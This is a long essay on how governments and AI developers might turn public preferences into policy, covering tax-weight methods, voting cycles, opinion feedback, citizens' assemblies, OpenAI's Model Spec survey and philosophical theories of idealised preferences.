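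More recently, Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, applied the inverse optimum to income tax, using all American income tax returns for 2012. He estimates that a tax cut worth $1 to people at the bottom costs the government about $1.15, because some of them change their earnings to claim larger tax credits. A cut worth $1 to people at the top costs only about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and paying tax on it. The tax schedule is therefore optimal for someone who values a dollar at the bottom about 1.77 times as much as a dollar at the top. All the implied weights are positive, so changing the schedule alone couldn't make everyone better off.

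Isaak and Jessen (2024), in *Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System*, simulated tax cuts of €100 a year for German households at different incomes. The German system of 2019 is optimal if an extra euro for the poorest tenth is worth about three times as much as one for middle-income households. At an income of €20,000, adjusted for household size, the implied weight on an extra euro was 1.1 for couples with children and 0.7 for lone parents.

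The German figures give an extra euro for the couple about 60% more weight than one for the lone parent because of how people respond to taxes. When low-to-middle incomes become more attractive, some better-off couples have one partner work less, which costs the government revenue. Helping couples at that income is therefore expensive, and under this method a willingness to bear the expense counts as a sign of how much society cares about an extra euro for them. When Isaak and Jessen analysed the same households with a standard model that restricts such responses, the couples' weights fell relative to those of single people. The values attributed to German society therefore depend on the economists' assumptions about who might stop working.

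The larger problem is circular reasoning. The method finds the weights for which no small reform is an improvement, so a government that puts those weights back into Ahmad and Stern's rule will conclude that it should change nothing. This would happen whether the taxes came from careful thought, lobbying or an old, unexamined compromise. If the taxes neglected the poor, for example, the method would give the poor a low weight, and the neglect would then seem justified under the rule.

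Dutch politics provides some evidence of how strongly existing policy affects these estimates. Dutch parties submit detailed plans to a government forecasting agency before elections. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election, from the socialists to the conservative liberals. As expected, the left-wing parties gave somewhat more weight to the poor and less to the rich. But all four gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and all stayed close to the weights implied by the existing system. The parties may have agreed about what people deserve. Or they may have made small changes to the taxes they inherited, in which case we can learn little from their plans about what they would have chosen from scratch.

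Implied weights are still useful for tasks that don't require the present system to be fair. A council can compare them with weights from a survey that asks residents how they would divide extra money between households, and treat a large gap as a reason for reform. Hendren mainly uses his weights as prices for moving money between people. Suppose a small bus scheme is worth $100 to the poor and costs the rich $130, so it seems to lose $30. By his estimates, taxing the $100 back from the poor would improve the government's budget by $115, and fully compensating the rich would cost only $84.50. The government would have $30.50 left to share out, so the scheme combined with a tax change could make everyone better off. If the government builds the scheme without changing taxes, it still has to judge whether the gain to the poor justifies the loss to the rich.

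### When fair-looking steps go in a circle

Weights based only on income leave out much of what people think matters to fairness. Many people would treat someone who can't work differently from someone who prefers not to, even at the same income. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed letting the weights depend on these other factors. A person's weight could be higher if they already pay more tax or had a disadvantaged childhood, and lower if they claim benefits but would work if there were none.

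Their test for a small reform that leaves revenue unchanged is simple. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s weight under present policy and $\Delta T_i$ is the change in their tax bill before they adjust their behaviour, the reform is desirable when

$$\sum_i g_i \, \Delta T_i < 0$$

which means that the weighted tax cuts exceed the weighted tax rises. The government never has to write down an overall goal. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge a cost, which is that their theory can judge small changes around a given system but can't rank two systems that each pass the test of having no desirable small reform nearby.

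Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that unless the weights have a particular structure, a government that follows them can approve a series of tax changes and end up where it started.

Take weights that rise with the tax a person pays, which Saez and Stantcheva suggest as a way to capture libertarian views. Dana and Eli can each do a demanding job that pays £40,000 or an easy one that pays £20,000, and each would need £8,000 more in take-home pay to accept the harder job. The government can set them different taxes, and so influence which job each of them takes. This example simplifies one of Sher's:

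| Policy | Dana | Eli | Compared with the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demanding job, pays £16,000 | Easy job, pays £4,000 | |
| 2 | Demanding job, pays £15,000 | Easy job, pays £5,000 | Better, because Dana pays more tax and so has the higher weight |
| 3 | Easy job, pays £3,000 | Demanding job, pays £17,000 | Equally good, because neither is better or worse off |
| 4 | Easy job, pays £4,000 | Demanding job, pays £16,000 | Better, because Eli now has the higher weight |
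| 1 | Demanding job, pays £16,000 | Easy job, pays £4,000 | Equally good, because neither is better or worse off |

In the move from policy 2 to policy 3, Dana's take-home pay falls from £25,000 to £17,000, which exactly matches the effort she saves. Eli's rises from £15,000 to £23,000, which matches his extra effort. The government collects £20,000 under every policy. After two improvements and two changes that do no harm, it is back at policy 1.

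The circle arises because tax bills affect the weights but don't count in their own right. A libertarian would probably care whether the heavy tax bill moves from Dana to Eli. The test treats that move as neutral because neither of them gains or loses, even though it determines who deserves help next.

On a hill, by contrast, someone who knows the slope at every point can calculate the difference in height between any two places, and any walk that returns to its starting point has a net climb of zero. Sher proves that the weights describe the slopes of a real hill only if each person's weight stays the same whenever their own well-being stays the same. Weights that meet this condition come from adding up individual utilities, after transforming each person's in some fixed way. In Sher's model, a government can still give extra weight to people with deprived childhoods, since a tax reform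 doesn't change anyone's childhood. It can't consistently base the weights on tax paid, or on whether someone's spending falls below a poverty line, because a change of job can alter both without changing the person's well-being.

Another version of Sher's paper shows that the circles can be as small as one likes, so keeping every reform small doesn't prevent them. This weakens one possible reply from Saez and Stantcheva, that they promised only local comparisons. The same version quotes the economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who had argued that only an overall social welfare function can rank policies consistently while respecting what everyone prefers.

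The result matters less to a government considering a single reform, which may only want to know who would gain and whether they deserve it. It is a serious problem for the stepwise method, which relies on many small improvements adding up to a large one. A government that wants to count fairness as well as well-being would do better to state how much of one it would give up for the other and judge every policy on that basis. Doing so would sometimes require it to favour a policy that nobody prefers for themselves.

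### Putting each step to a vote

A government could avoid choosing weights by letting people vote on each proposed change. But majority voting can also cycle, which is why it fails to meet all the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Cycles are especially likely when people are voting on how to divide something.

Suppose three people share £100 and each votes for whichever proposal gives them more. The first two start with £50 each and the third with nothing, or (50, 50, 0).

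- Someone proposes (60, 0, 40). The first and third people gain, so it passes.
- Someone proposes (0, 45, 55). The second and third gain, so it passes.
- Someone proposes (50, 50, 0). The first and second gain, so it passes, and they are back at the start.

Making the steps smaller doesn't prevent cycles. The group could go from (40, 35, 25) to (41, 36, 23), then to (42, 34, 24) and back to (40, 35, 25). Two people gain at each step, and nobody's share changes by more than £2. Whatever the split, two people can take a little from the third.

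Voting can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the group starts with an almost equal split of (33, 33, 34) and proposals are allowed to waste money. It could vote for (50, 50, 0), then (51, 0, 1), then (0, 1, 2). Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet after three votes £97 has gone and all three people have less than they started with. This happens because they compare only the current split with the proposed one and don't consider later votes.

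In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such problems extend well beyond dividing money. Suppose a policy has at least two dimensions, such as spending on buses and spending on parks, and people prefer policies closer to their own ideal. Unless their ideals are balanced around a central point, some series of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Whoever decides what to vote on next could therefore, in principle, move the town to any policy, with majority support at every step. Norman Schofield later showed that, with enough dimensions, a series of small steps that each win a majority can also lead back to the starting policy.

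Real committees seem more stable than this. In experiments published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott found that groups' decisions tended to cluster even when no option could beat all the others. Many legislatures also vote on one issue at a time, which limits the cycles that can arise. McKelvey's theorem shows what an organiser with full control of the agenda could do, not what usually happens. Still, a council that plans to vote on a series of changes should decide in advance who may propose them and in what order.

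Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, propose having voters edit a policy instead of choosing between two versions. The organisers draw voters at random, one at a time. Each may change the current proposal in any way within a set distance, and passes the result to the next voter. The permitted distance shrinks over time.

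Suppose five residents want the council to spend £2 million, £3 million, £4 million, £8 million and £13 million on buses. If the proposal stands at £6 million, three of them would lower it and two would raise it, so over many turns it drifts down. It settles at £4 million, the middle resident's ideal, where two residents would raise it and two would lower it.

The distance each person can move the proposal has to shrink at the right rate. If the first person can move it by £1 million and the limit then halves each turn, the moves can never total more than £2 million, so the process may stall before it reaches the middle. If the limit never shrinks, the proposal keeps moving around without settling. Limits of £1 million, then a half, a third, a quarter of that amount and so on work because the total possible movement has no upper bound but the individual moves become tiny.

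Whether the result is best for the group depends on how each resident's loss grows with the gap between the proposal and their ideal. If the loss equals the gap, £4 million is best, with the smallest total loss, £16 million. If the loss grows with the square of the gap, so that large gaps hurt much more than small ones, the best figure is the average, £6 million. The process would still settle at £4 million, because the resident who wants £13 million has no more influence than the others.

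When a budget has several items, the limit on each move must also suit the way people judge budgets. Garg and colleagues prove that the process reaches the point with the smallest total loss for certain pairings of limits and preferences. If people judge a budget by its straight-line distance from their ideal, the limit should also be on straight-line distance. If they add up the gaps on each item, each item should have its own limit. The organisers therefore need to know something about people's preferences before they start. The proofs also assume that people edit honestly. A voter who expects later voters to restore the parks budget, for example, could use her whole move on buses.

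Garg and colleagues tried the method on the US federal budget with over 2,000 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They tested three kinds of limit: on the total change, on straight-line distance and on the change to each item. An experiment like this can show whether people can use the method and whether the proposal settles, but not whether it settles on the best budget, because nobody knows what that is. The workers also had little reason to edit strategically, because their choices had no effect on real spending.

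Editing wouldn't settle how to divide the £100 either. Each person drawn would move some money to themselves, and over many turns the three people's changes would roughly cancel out, whatever the current split. The shrinking limit would eventually stop the process, but the final split would depend on the starting split and who was drawn first. To decide who should have more, the group would still need some view of how much a pound matters to each of them.

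## Repeating the step when preferences and policies change each other

After running its late buses for a year, the council surveys residents again and decides what to do next. It can correct its mistakes this way only under three conditions. First, it must ask similar people the same question each time, or it can't tell a change in opinion from a change in the survey. Second, somebody must have a duty to act on the answers, or at least to explain publicly why they won't. Third, the council must be able to undo the step. It can cancel a bus within a month, but it can't easily get back a depot it has sold, even if residents regret the sale.

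Delays can also make the policy overshoot. Suppose residents want 20 late departures a night and have 4, and each year the council orders half of what is missing. If the new departures start within the year, the service grows to 12, then 16, then 18. If they take two years to start, the council orders another 8 in the second year because the gap looks as large as before, and the service grows to 24 before it comes back down.

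Even a fast, reversible loop has a further problem, which is that each step can change the preferences that the next survey measures.

### Opinion as a thermostat

Surveys usually ask whether people want more or less of something, and the answer depends on how much they already have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat until the room is warm enough. In symbols,

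$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the amount of a policy at time $t$, $P^*_t$ is the amount the public prefers and $R_t$ is its demand for more. When the council goes from 4 late departures to 12, $R$ falls from 16 to 8, although residents still want 20.

Wlezien tested the model with a question that American surveys have asked in the same words since 1973: whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health, welfare and so on. He measured demand by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". Nobody can observe $P^*$ directly, so he needed substitutes for it. For defence, he used the gap between the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union and the share who liked it. He then estimated

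$$\Delta R = \beta_1 \Delta P^* + \beta_2 \Delta P + e$$

where $\Delta$ means the change since the previous year and $e$ is the error. If the public behaves like a thermostat, $\beta_2$ should be negative, and it was. When Congress set aside more money for defence, demand for more fell, and when Congress cut back, demand rose. The same was true across a set of five social programmes. He had only 15 years of figures for social appropriations, so this was a fairly thin test.

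Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, used data up to 2019 on education, the environment, health and welfare. They found that people mostly reacted to total social spending rather than to spending in each area separately, so a rise in the schools budget could reduce demand for health spending. The president's party also had a separate effect, with demand for social spending tending to fall under Democrats and rise under Republicans.

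Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, who develop the model further in *Degrees of Democracy*, find that the whole public adjusts, including people who know little about politics, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). They have also found that television and newspapers give a good indication of which way policy is heading, which may explain how people who rarely follow politics can respond to budgets.

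This makes trends hard to interpret. If the share of residents who want more late buses drops from 60% to 35% after the council adds some, residents may have become less keen on buses, or they may have got what they wanted. The council can help distinguish these explanations by also asking whether people would keep the present service. It can also look at demand in wards that got no new buses, although demand may fall there too if opinion responds to total spending. The American questions are also limited because people can ask for more of everything without saying who should pay.

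### Wanting what one has

The thermostatic equation is simplest to use if the policy doesn't affect $P^*$, but people often get used to a policy and come to want more of it. Suppose residents with no late buses would want 10 departures, and each departure they get makes them want another half:

$$P^* = 10 + 0.5P$$

With 4 departures they want 12. If the council provides 12, they want 16, and if it provides 16, they want 18. The process settles at 20, twice what they would have asked for at the start. If each new departure made them want at least one more, demand would keep growing, and a council that followed the surveys would expand the service until it ran out of money.

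A policy can also create its own support by making its beneficiaries more powerful. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that Social Security, the American state pension, turned older people into one of the country's most politically active groups by giving them money, free time and a benefit to defend. Strong support for the pension therefore reflects the influence of its beneficiaries as well as its merits.

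People can also adapt by wanting less. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's account, people form adaptive preferences when they unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished this from learning. A resident who has never been able to get home from evening classes may say that they don't interest her. If she enrols as soon as there is a bus, her lack of interest was probably adaptive. A resident who has taken a class and found it dull still won't want to enrol when there is a bus.

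Amartya Sen thought satisfaction was a dangerous guide for governments because people adapt to their circumstances. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows reported ill or indifferent health, although widows were an exceptionally deprived group. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who seemed to feel no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Both philosophers concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do, such as live in good health or move about safely, as well as what they ask for. Nussbaum drew up a list of these abilities that she thought every government should guarantee.

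The philosopher Harriet Baber objects that many people who seem to have adapted have simply taken the best option open to them. A woman who stays in a bad job may very much want a better one and know there isn't one. If so, her preferences need no correction, and she needs more options. On either view, low demand in a ward that has never had an evening bus is weak evidence that its residents don't want one, and the council would learn more from a trial than from another survey.

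### Whether later approval can justify a step

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre. Roughly a third of residents had supported the idea beforehand. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth, and in September just over half of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. By 2011 support was close to 70%. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped evaluate the scheme, found that many people who had changed their minds believed they had held the same view all along.

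If approval counts only before a step, Stockholm should never have started its congestion charge trial. The best argument for counting approval afterwards is that people then know what they are judging. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By September 2006, Stockholm's drivers had lived with the charge for months and then, after the trial ended in July, without it for several weeks.

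But some policies produce approval in ways that shouldn't count. Rosemary Carter, writing on paternalism in 1977, argued that later consent can justify interfering with someone, but not if the interference distorted their judgement. Brainwashing clearly does this, but habit is harder to classify. Residents may approve of a charge because the streets are quieter, which is a reason to approve, or because they have stopped noticing the charge, which is a weak one.

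Elizabeth Harman showed in 2009 that even reasonable approval can be a poor guide to what someone should have done. Parents who decline to cure a baby's deafness may later be glad, because they love the person he became, and his deafness shaped him. Their gladness is reasonable, but they may still have been wrong to refuse the cure. Similarly, people who move to a town because of its new tram will be glad that the council built it, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

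If residents would come to like a pedestrian square but would equally come to like a car park, the council can't use their later approval to decide which to build. It would need to know whether people who had lived with both would still prefer the square.

Later approval therefore counts most when people have experienced the alternative, can still go back to it and changed their minds because of something they learned. Stockholm largely met these conditions, but only within the city. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which went against the congestion charge overall, and the national government reintroduced it anyway.

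### What governments did with assemblies' recommendations

Most citizens' assemblies can only advise, so their effect depends on what governments do with the advice. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, consisted of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each report within four months but missed that deadline for several.

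The convention recommended 18 amendments to the constitution. By the end of 2018, governments had put three of them to a referendum, and voters had approved two, which allowed same-sex marriage and removed the offence of blasphemy. The adoption rate is 17% if adoption means holding a vote and 11% if it means changing the constitution. Both figures give equal weight to allowing same-sex marriage and lowering the minimum age for presidents, which voters rejected. They also leave out the convention's 20 or so recommendations for ordinary laws and parliamentary procedure.

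Ireland's next assembly recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. But it can be hard to say whether a government has adopted an assembly's recommendation. In 2021 an assembly on gender equality proposed replacing a constitutional clause about women's life in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government put forward weaker wording, under which the state would only "strive" to support care within families, and 74% of voters rejected it in March 2024. Observers could count the assembly's recommendation as accepted, diluted or defeated.

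In France, 150 people chosen by lot produced 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, regulators or voters, but he rejected three immediately. The environmental news site Reporterre concluded in 2021 that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the proposals in full, weakened more than a third and dropped about half. Ministers gave a much more favourable account. Much of the difference depends on whether weakened proposals count as adopted. For example, the participants proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but parliament set the limit at two and a half hours. The participants rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10.

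International figures look better. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2020 that public bodies had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the panels for which it had data, and all of them in 36%. But it had data for only 55 of nearly 300 panels, and organisers are probably more likely to report on recommendations that were acted on. A government could make the count more credible by defining "adopted in full", "changed" and "rejected" before the assembly reports, and by letting members say which recommendations matter most.

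### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. Pilot studies with around 1,000 people led to some changes in the February 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt that August to revise the text using public opinion.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. It didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests, mostly on subjects where people could reasonably disagree.

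To find out where the Spec departed from these preferences, researchers had an AI model read it and rank the same answers. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't measure how much of the Spec people approved of, because the ranker had already been trained on human preference data and its rankings could have matched theirs for reasons unrelated to the text. A different model might also have interpreted the Spec differently.

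The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed a change to the Spec and the ranker tested whether it would bring the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher drafted the change and a model checked it against participants' written reasons. The second method picked up subtler points, such as the value people placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it would be too slow for a much larger survey.

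The results then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, lists the main outcomes:

| Subject | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clarification that the permission applies whatever the topic, politician or party | In the Spec by October 2025 |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, although many participants wanted more of it | Still barred in October 2025 |
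| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share supported it | Shelved in March 2026 |

In the October version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) confirms the first two outcomes and says it was still exploring the third. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that erotica was coming to ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that, in testing, engineers then had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. After two delays, OpenAI put the feature off indefinitely because staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

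So the survey supplied proposals and OpenAI made the decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group from across its departments approves the final text. The refusal on tailored political content is easy to defend. Participants compared answers to one request at a time, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. But nobody outside OpenAI could have made it accept a change, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final wording was what they had meant. The clearest success, on political content, clarified something the Spec already allowed.

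A new rule also takes time to affect behaviour. When OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Spec, it measured 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. If people still disliked a model's answers after a rule change, the company would have to find out whether the rule was wrong or the model wasn't following it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research in both fields, concludes that AI companies have explored public input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. It notes that earlier experiments funded by OpenAI struggled with shifting opinion, biased selection of participants and polarising issues. The 2025 exercise changed the text, but too little to overturn that conclusion.

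### CoVal and Global Dialogues

Rankings show which answer people prefer but not why. Participants in the same study had also rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released these data, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some criteria conflict. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted Islamic context.

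An answer earns points for each criterion $i$ it meets, and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. Before that division, the total is

$$\sum_{i \text{ met}} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the criterion's average rating and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root keeps popular criteria from swamping the rest, but it is very generous to individuals. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so one participant who gives their own idea a 10 adds as many points as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5.

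A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. To test both versions, they asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs. They are accurate enough to show where a model departs from what a group wants, which is how Hitzig and colleagues suggest using them, but not to replace asking people.

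CoVal analyses one round of opinion in more depth, while Global Dialogues, an international survey on AI, surveys the public every other month. It held seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. That page calls the sample representative, but the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, on the eighth round, describes the survey as a structured dialogue and not a nationally representative poll, and reports that 67% of participants were under 35.

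The eighth round shows how easily a single question could mislead a policymaker. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose direct cash payments and 9% chose government grants or better services. The project's suggested explanation is that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. People may also expect different things from a global fund than from their own community.

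Global Dialogues provides the regular measurement that the stepwise method needs, but its topics vary from round to round, which limits the trends it can show. Also, no decision-maker has a duty to respond to its results.

### Strategic answers, agendas and fatigue

People who know that their answers will influence the next step have a reason to exaggerate. If the council sets the number of buses at the average that residents request, someone who wants 20 when most people want 10 would do better to ask for 100. Using the middle request instead of the average removes that incentive in a single round. But in a repeated survey, a resident who is happy with the service may keep answering "too few" because she fears that saying so would lead to cuts.

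Organised groups can do much more damage when anyone can respond. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly against the existing rules, and one college student sent 7.7 million in favour. As with opt-in panels, random selection largely prevents this.

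It doesn't prevent the organisers from controlling the agenda. Ireland's parliament gave the Convention on the Constitution eight topics and let the members add others. The members added economic, social and cultural rights, and 85% of them voted to strengthen these rights in the constitution, but no government has held a referendum on the change. The German-speaking community of Belgium has tried to deal with both problems since 2019. A standing council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, decides what its assemblies will discuss, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

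Participants also get tired and some stop answering, while those who continue may learn which answers lead to more questions. Households in the US government's main employment survey give eight interviews over 16 months. In early 2014, the unemployment rate was about 7.5% among people in their first month of interviews and 6.1% among those in their last, although the two groups should have been nearly identical. Repeated questioning probably affects answers about opinions at least as much as answers about work. The council could replace a fifth of its panel in each round and compare the newcomers' answers with everyone else's to see how much the repeated questioning, rather than the buses, had changed what people said.

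## What an idealised target specifies, and whether it can be found

Even if the council repeats its survey often, residents' answers depend on what they believe and how they feel at the time. People who favour an idealised target want to correct for this before choosing a policy.

### The case for idealising

Many current preferences rest on mistakes. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give the example of a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks the bleach in it is water. Ignorance can also stop people from wanting what would be good for them. As Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a person who would love pineapple may have no desire for it because he has never tasted it.

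Other preferences are malicious. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, tried to deal with both problems in a 1977 essay. He wanted social welfare to depend on people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they were true in this sense. He argued that morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

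The exclusion is necessary because being well informed does not stop a sadist from wanting to hurt people. But deciding what to exclude requires a moral judgement that information cannot supply. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, for example, yet a resident who resents the better buses in richer wards may have a fair complaint. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, also objects to discarding choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. He considers this inconsistent with the rest of the theory and potentially hostile to liberty. The danger to liberty is greatest when officials overrule people's choices about their own lives.

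The third argument is about mistakes nobody has noticed yet. Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and giving it their values. According to Arbital, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and later generations could not have changed its goal. This argument is much stronger for a machine with permanent goals than for a council, which can change its policy when residents change their views.

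The Greeks would have needed to specify which changes of mind count as progress, such as those that come from learning a fact or hearing a new argument. They could not have solved the problem by letting the machine's values drift, because a change is not always an improvement. Telling it to predict what people would think in a thousand years and act on that would also have failed, because the machine's own actions would affect the answer, and by then people might have damaged their minds by trying to modify them.

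### Full-information theories

Philosophers had worked on a similar problem for individuals. They asked what makes something good for a person, and many answered that the person would want it if fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces these full-information theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection to what could motivate that person, and that people's motives are better guides when they understand the facts.

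In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a resident wants never to travel by bus at night. In the account given by Velleman (1988), *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, she would first gather all the information that might affect this desire, drawing on current science, publicly available evidence and logic. She would then bring it to mind repeatedly and vividly, without anyone praising or shaming her. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire in this sense.

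A person could come fairly close to carrying out this test, but picturing facts vividly can distort desires as well as inform them. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who kept vividly in mind what goes on inside people's stomachs might no longer want to eat in company, though it would be odd to conclude that wanting to do so is irrational.

Peter Railton changed the question. A fully informed person has different needs from the real one, so copying her desires can give bad advice. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a version of her who knew everything would have no desire to, because she would already know. In Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*, the informed version is therefore an adviser:

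1. Start with an actual person, A.
2. Imagine A with full factual information, including about himself, and with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Call this person A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, if he were about to be in A's place.

For Railton, what is good for a person, A, is what an informed version of that person, A+, would want A to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, explains that such claims are true because of facts about the particular person's dispositions. What is good can therefore differ from person to person without being a matter of opinion.

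### Can anyone compare every life?

In the bleach and milk cases, the adviser needs only one missing fact. To say which career or marriage would be best for A, A+ would have to know what each possible life was like. In 1994 Sobel argued that nobody could know this about all of them at once, because some experiences are possible only for people who haven't had certain others. Someone who has already had many first kisses, for example, can't find out what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

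Sobel considered letting A+ live each life in turn, wiping his memory between lives and restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive A+ mad. A defender could stipulate that A+ stays sane, but a person who could stay sane through this may be too unlike A to advise him.

Connie Rosati (1995) made a related argument, which Norlin (1995) illustrates with ice cream. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach keeps the same tastes whichever she picks, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which tastes to have. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

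The order in which A+ learns things may matter too. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and someone who hears the case for a religious life first may respond differently to the other nine. Velleman adds that the same fact can move people differently depending on how they represent it to themselves, much as survey answers depend on wording. Unless A+ would reach the same conclusion under every order and description, "what A would want if fully informed" has several answers, and the person who sets the order determines which one A+ gives.

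Norlin replies that Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that such a person is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to full information. A more modest theory could refer to everything A is capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. This change seems wise because it keeps the easy cases. Nobody has to compare all possible lives to see that bleach is a mistake. However, the modest theory no longer guarantees that we can identify a best life for everyone.

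Muehlhauser and Williamson offer another way out, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for resolving moral uncertainty. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and these versions would vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. None of them would have to live every life, so the memory wiping would be unnecessary. But somebody has to choose the members, and if most of the lives A could lead would drive him mad, most members chosen at random would be mad too. The members may also disagree about how to weigh one version's strong wish against another's weak one, which is the problem Harsanyi faced in comparing different people.

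In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it an excellent idea, but he doesn't want a model of him to count that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the model predict what each life would be like and evaluate it by his present values. This works well for heroin but less well for Rosati's example of a determinedly obtuse person, who would stay obtuse if he judged by his present values.

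Sobel also worried that A+ might find the real A's life so limited that he would rather A were dead. Yudkowsky suggests this would come from a known quirk of human judgement. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so A+ would experience a return to A's life as a terrible loss. A model that corrected for this quirk could take into account that A would experience small improvements as gains. Another commenter adds that the natural advice would be to make A's life more like A+'s.

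### Why listen to the informed self?

Even if the adviser exists, A may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin presents Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt this causes, but the woman has none. The adviser's wishes may therefore matter no more to her than an imaginary chocolate lover's wishes matter to someone who hates chocolate.

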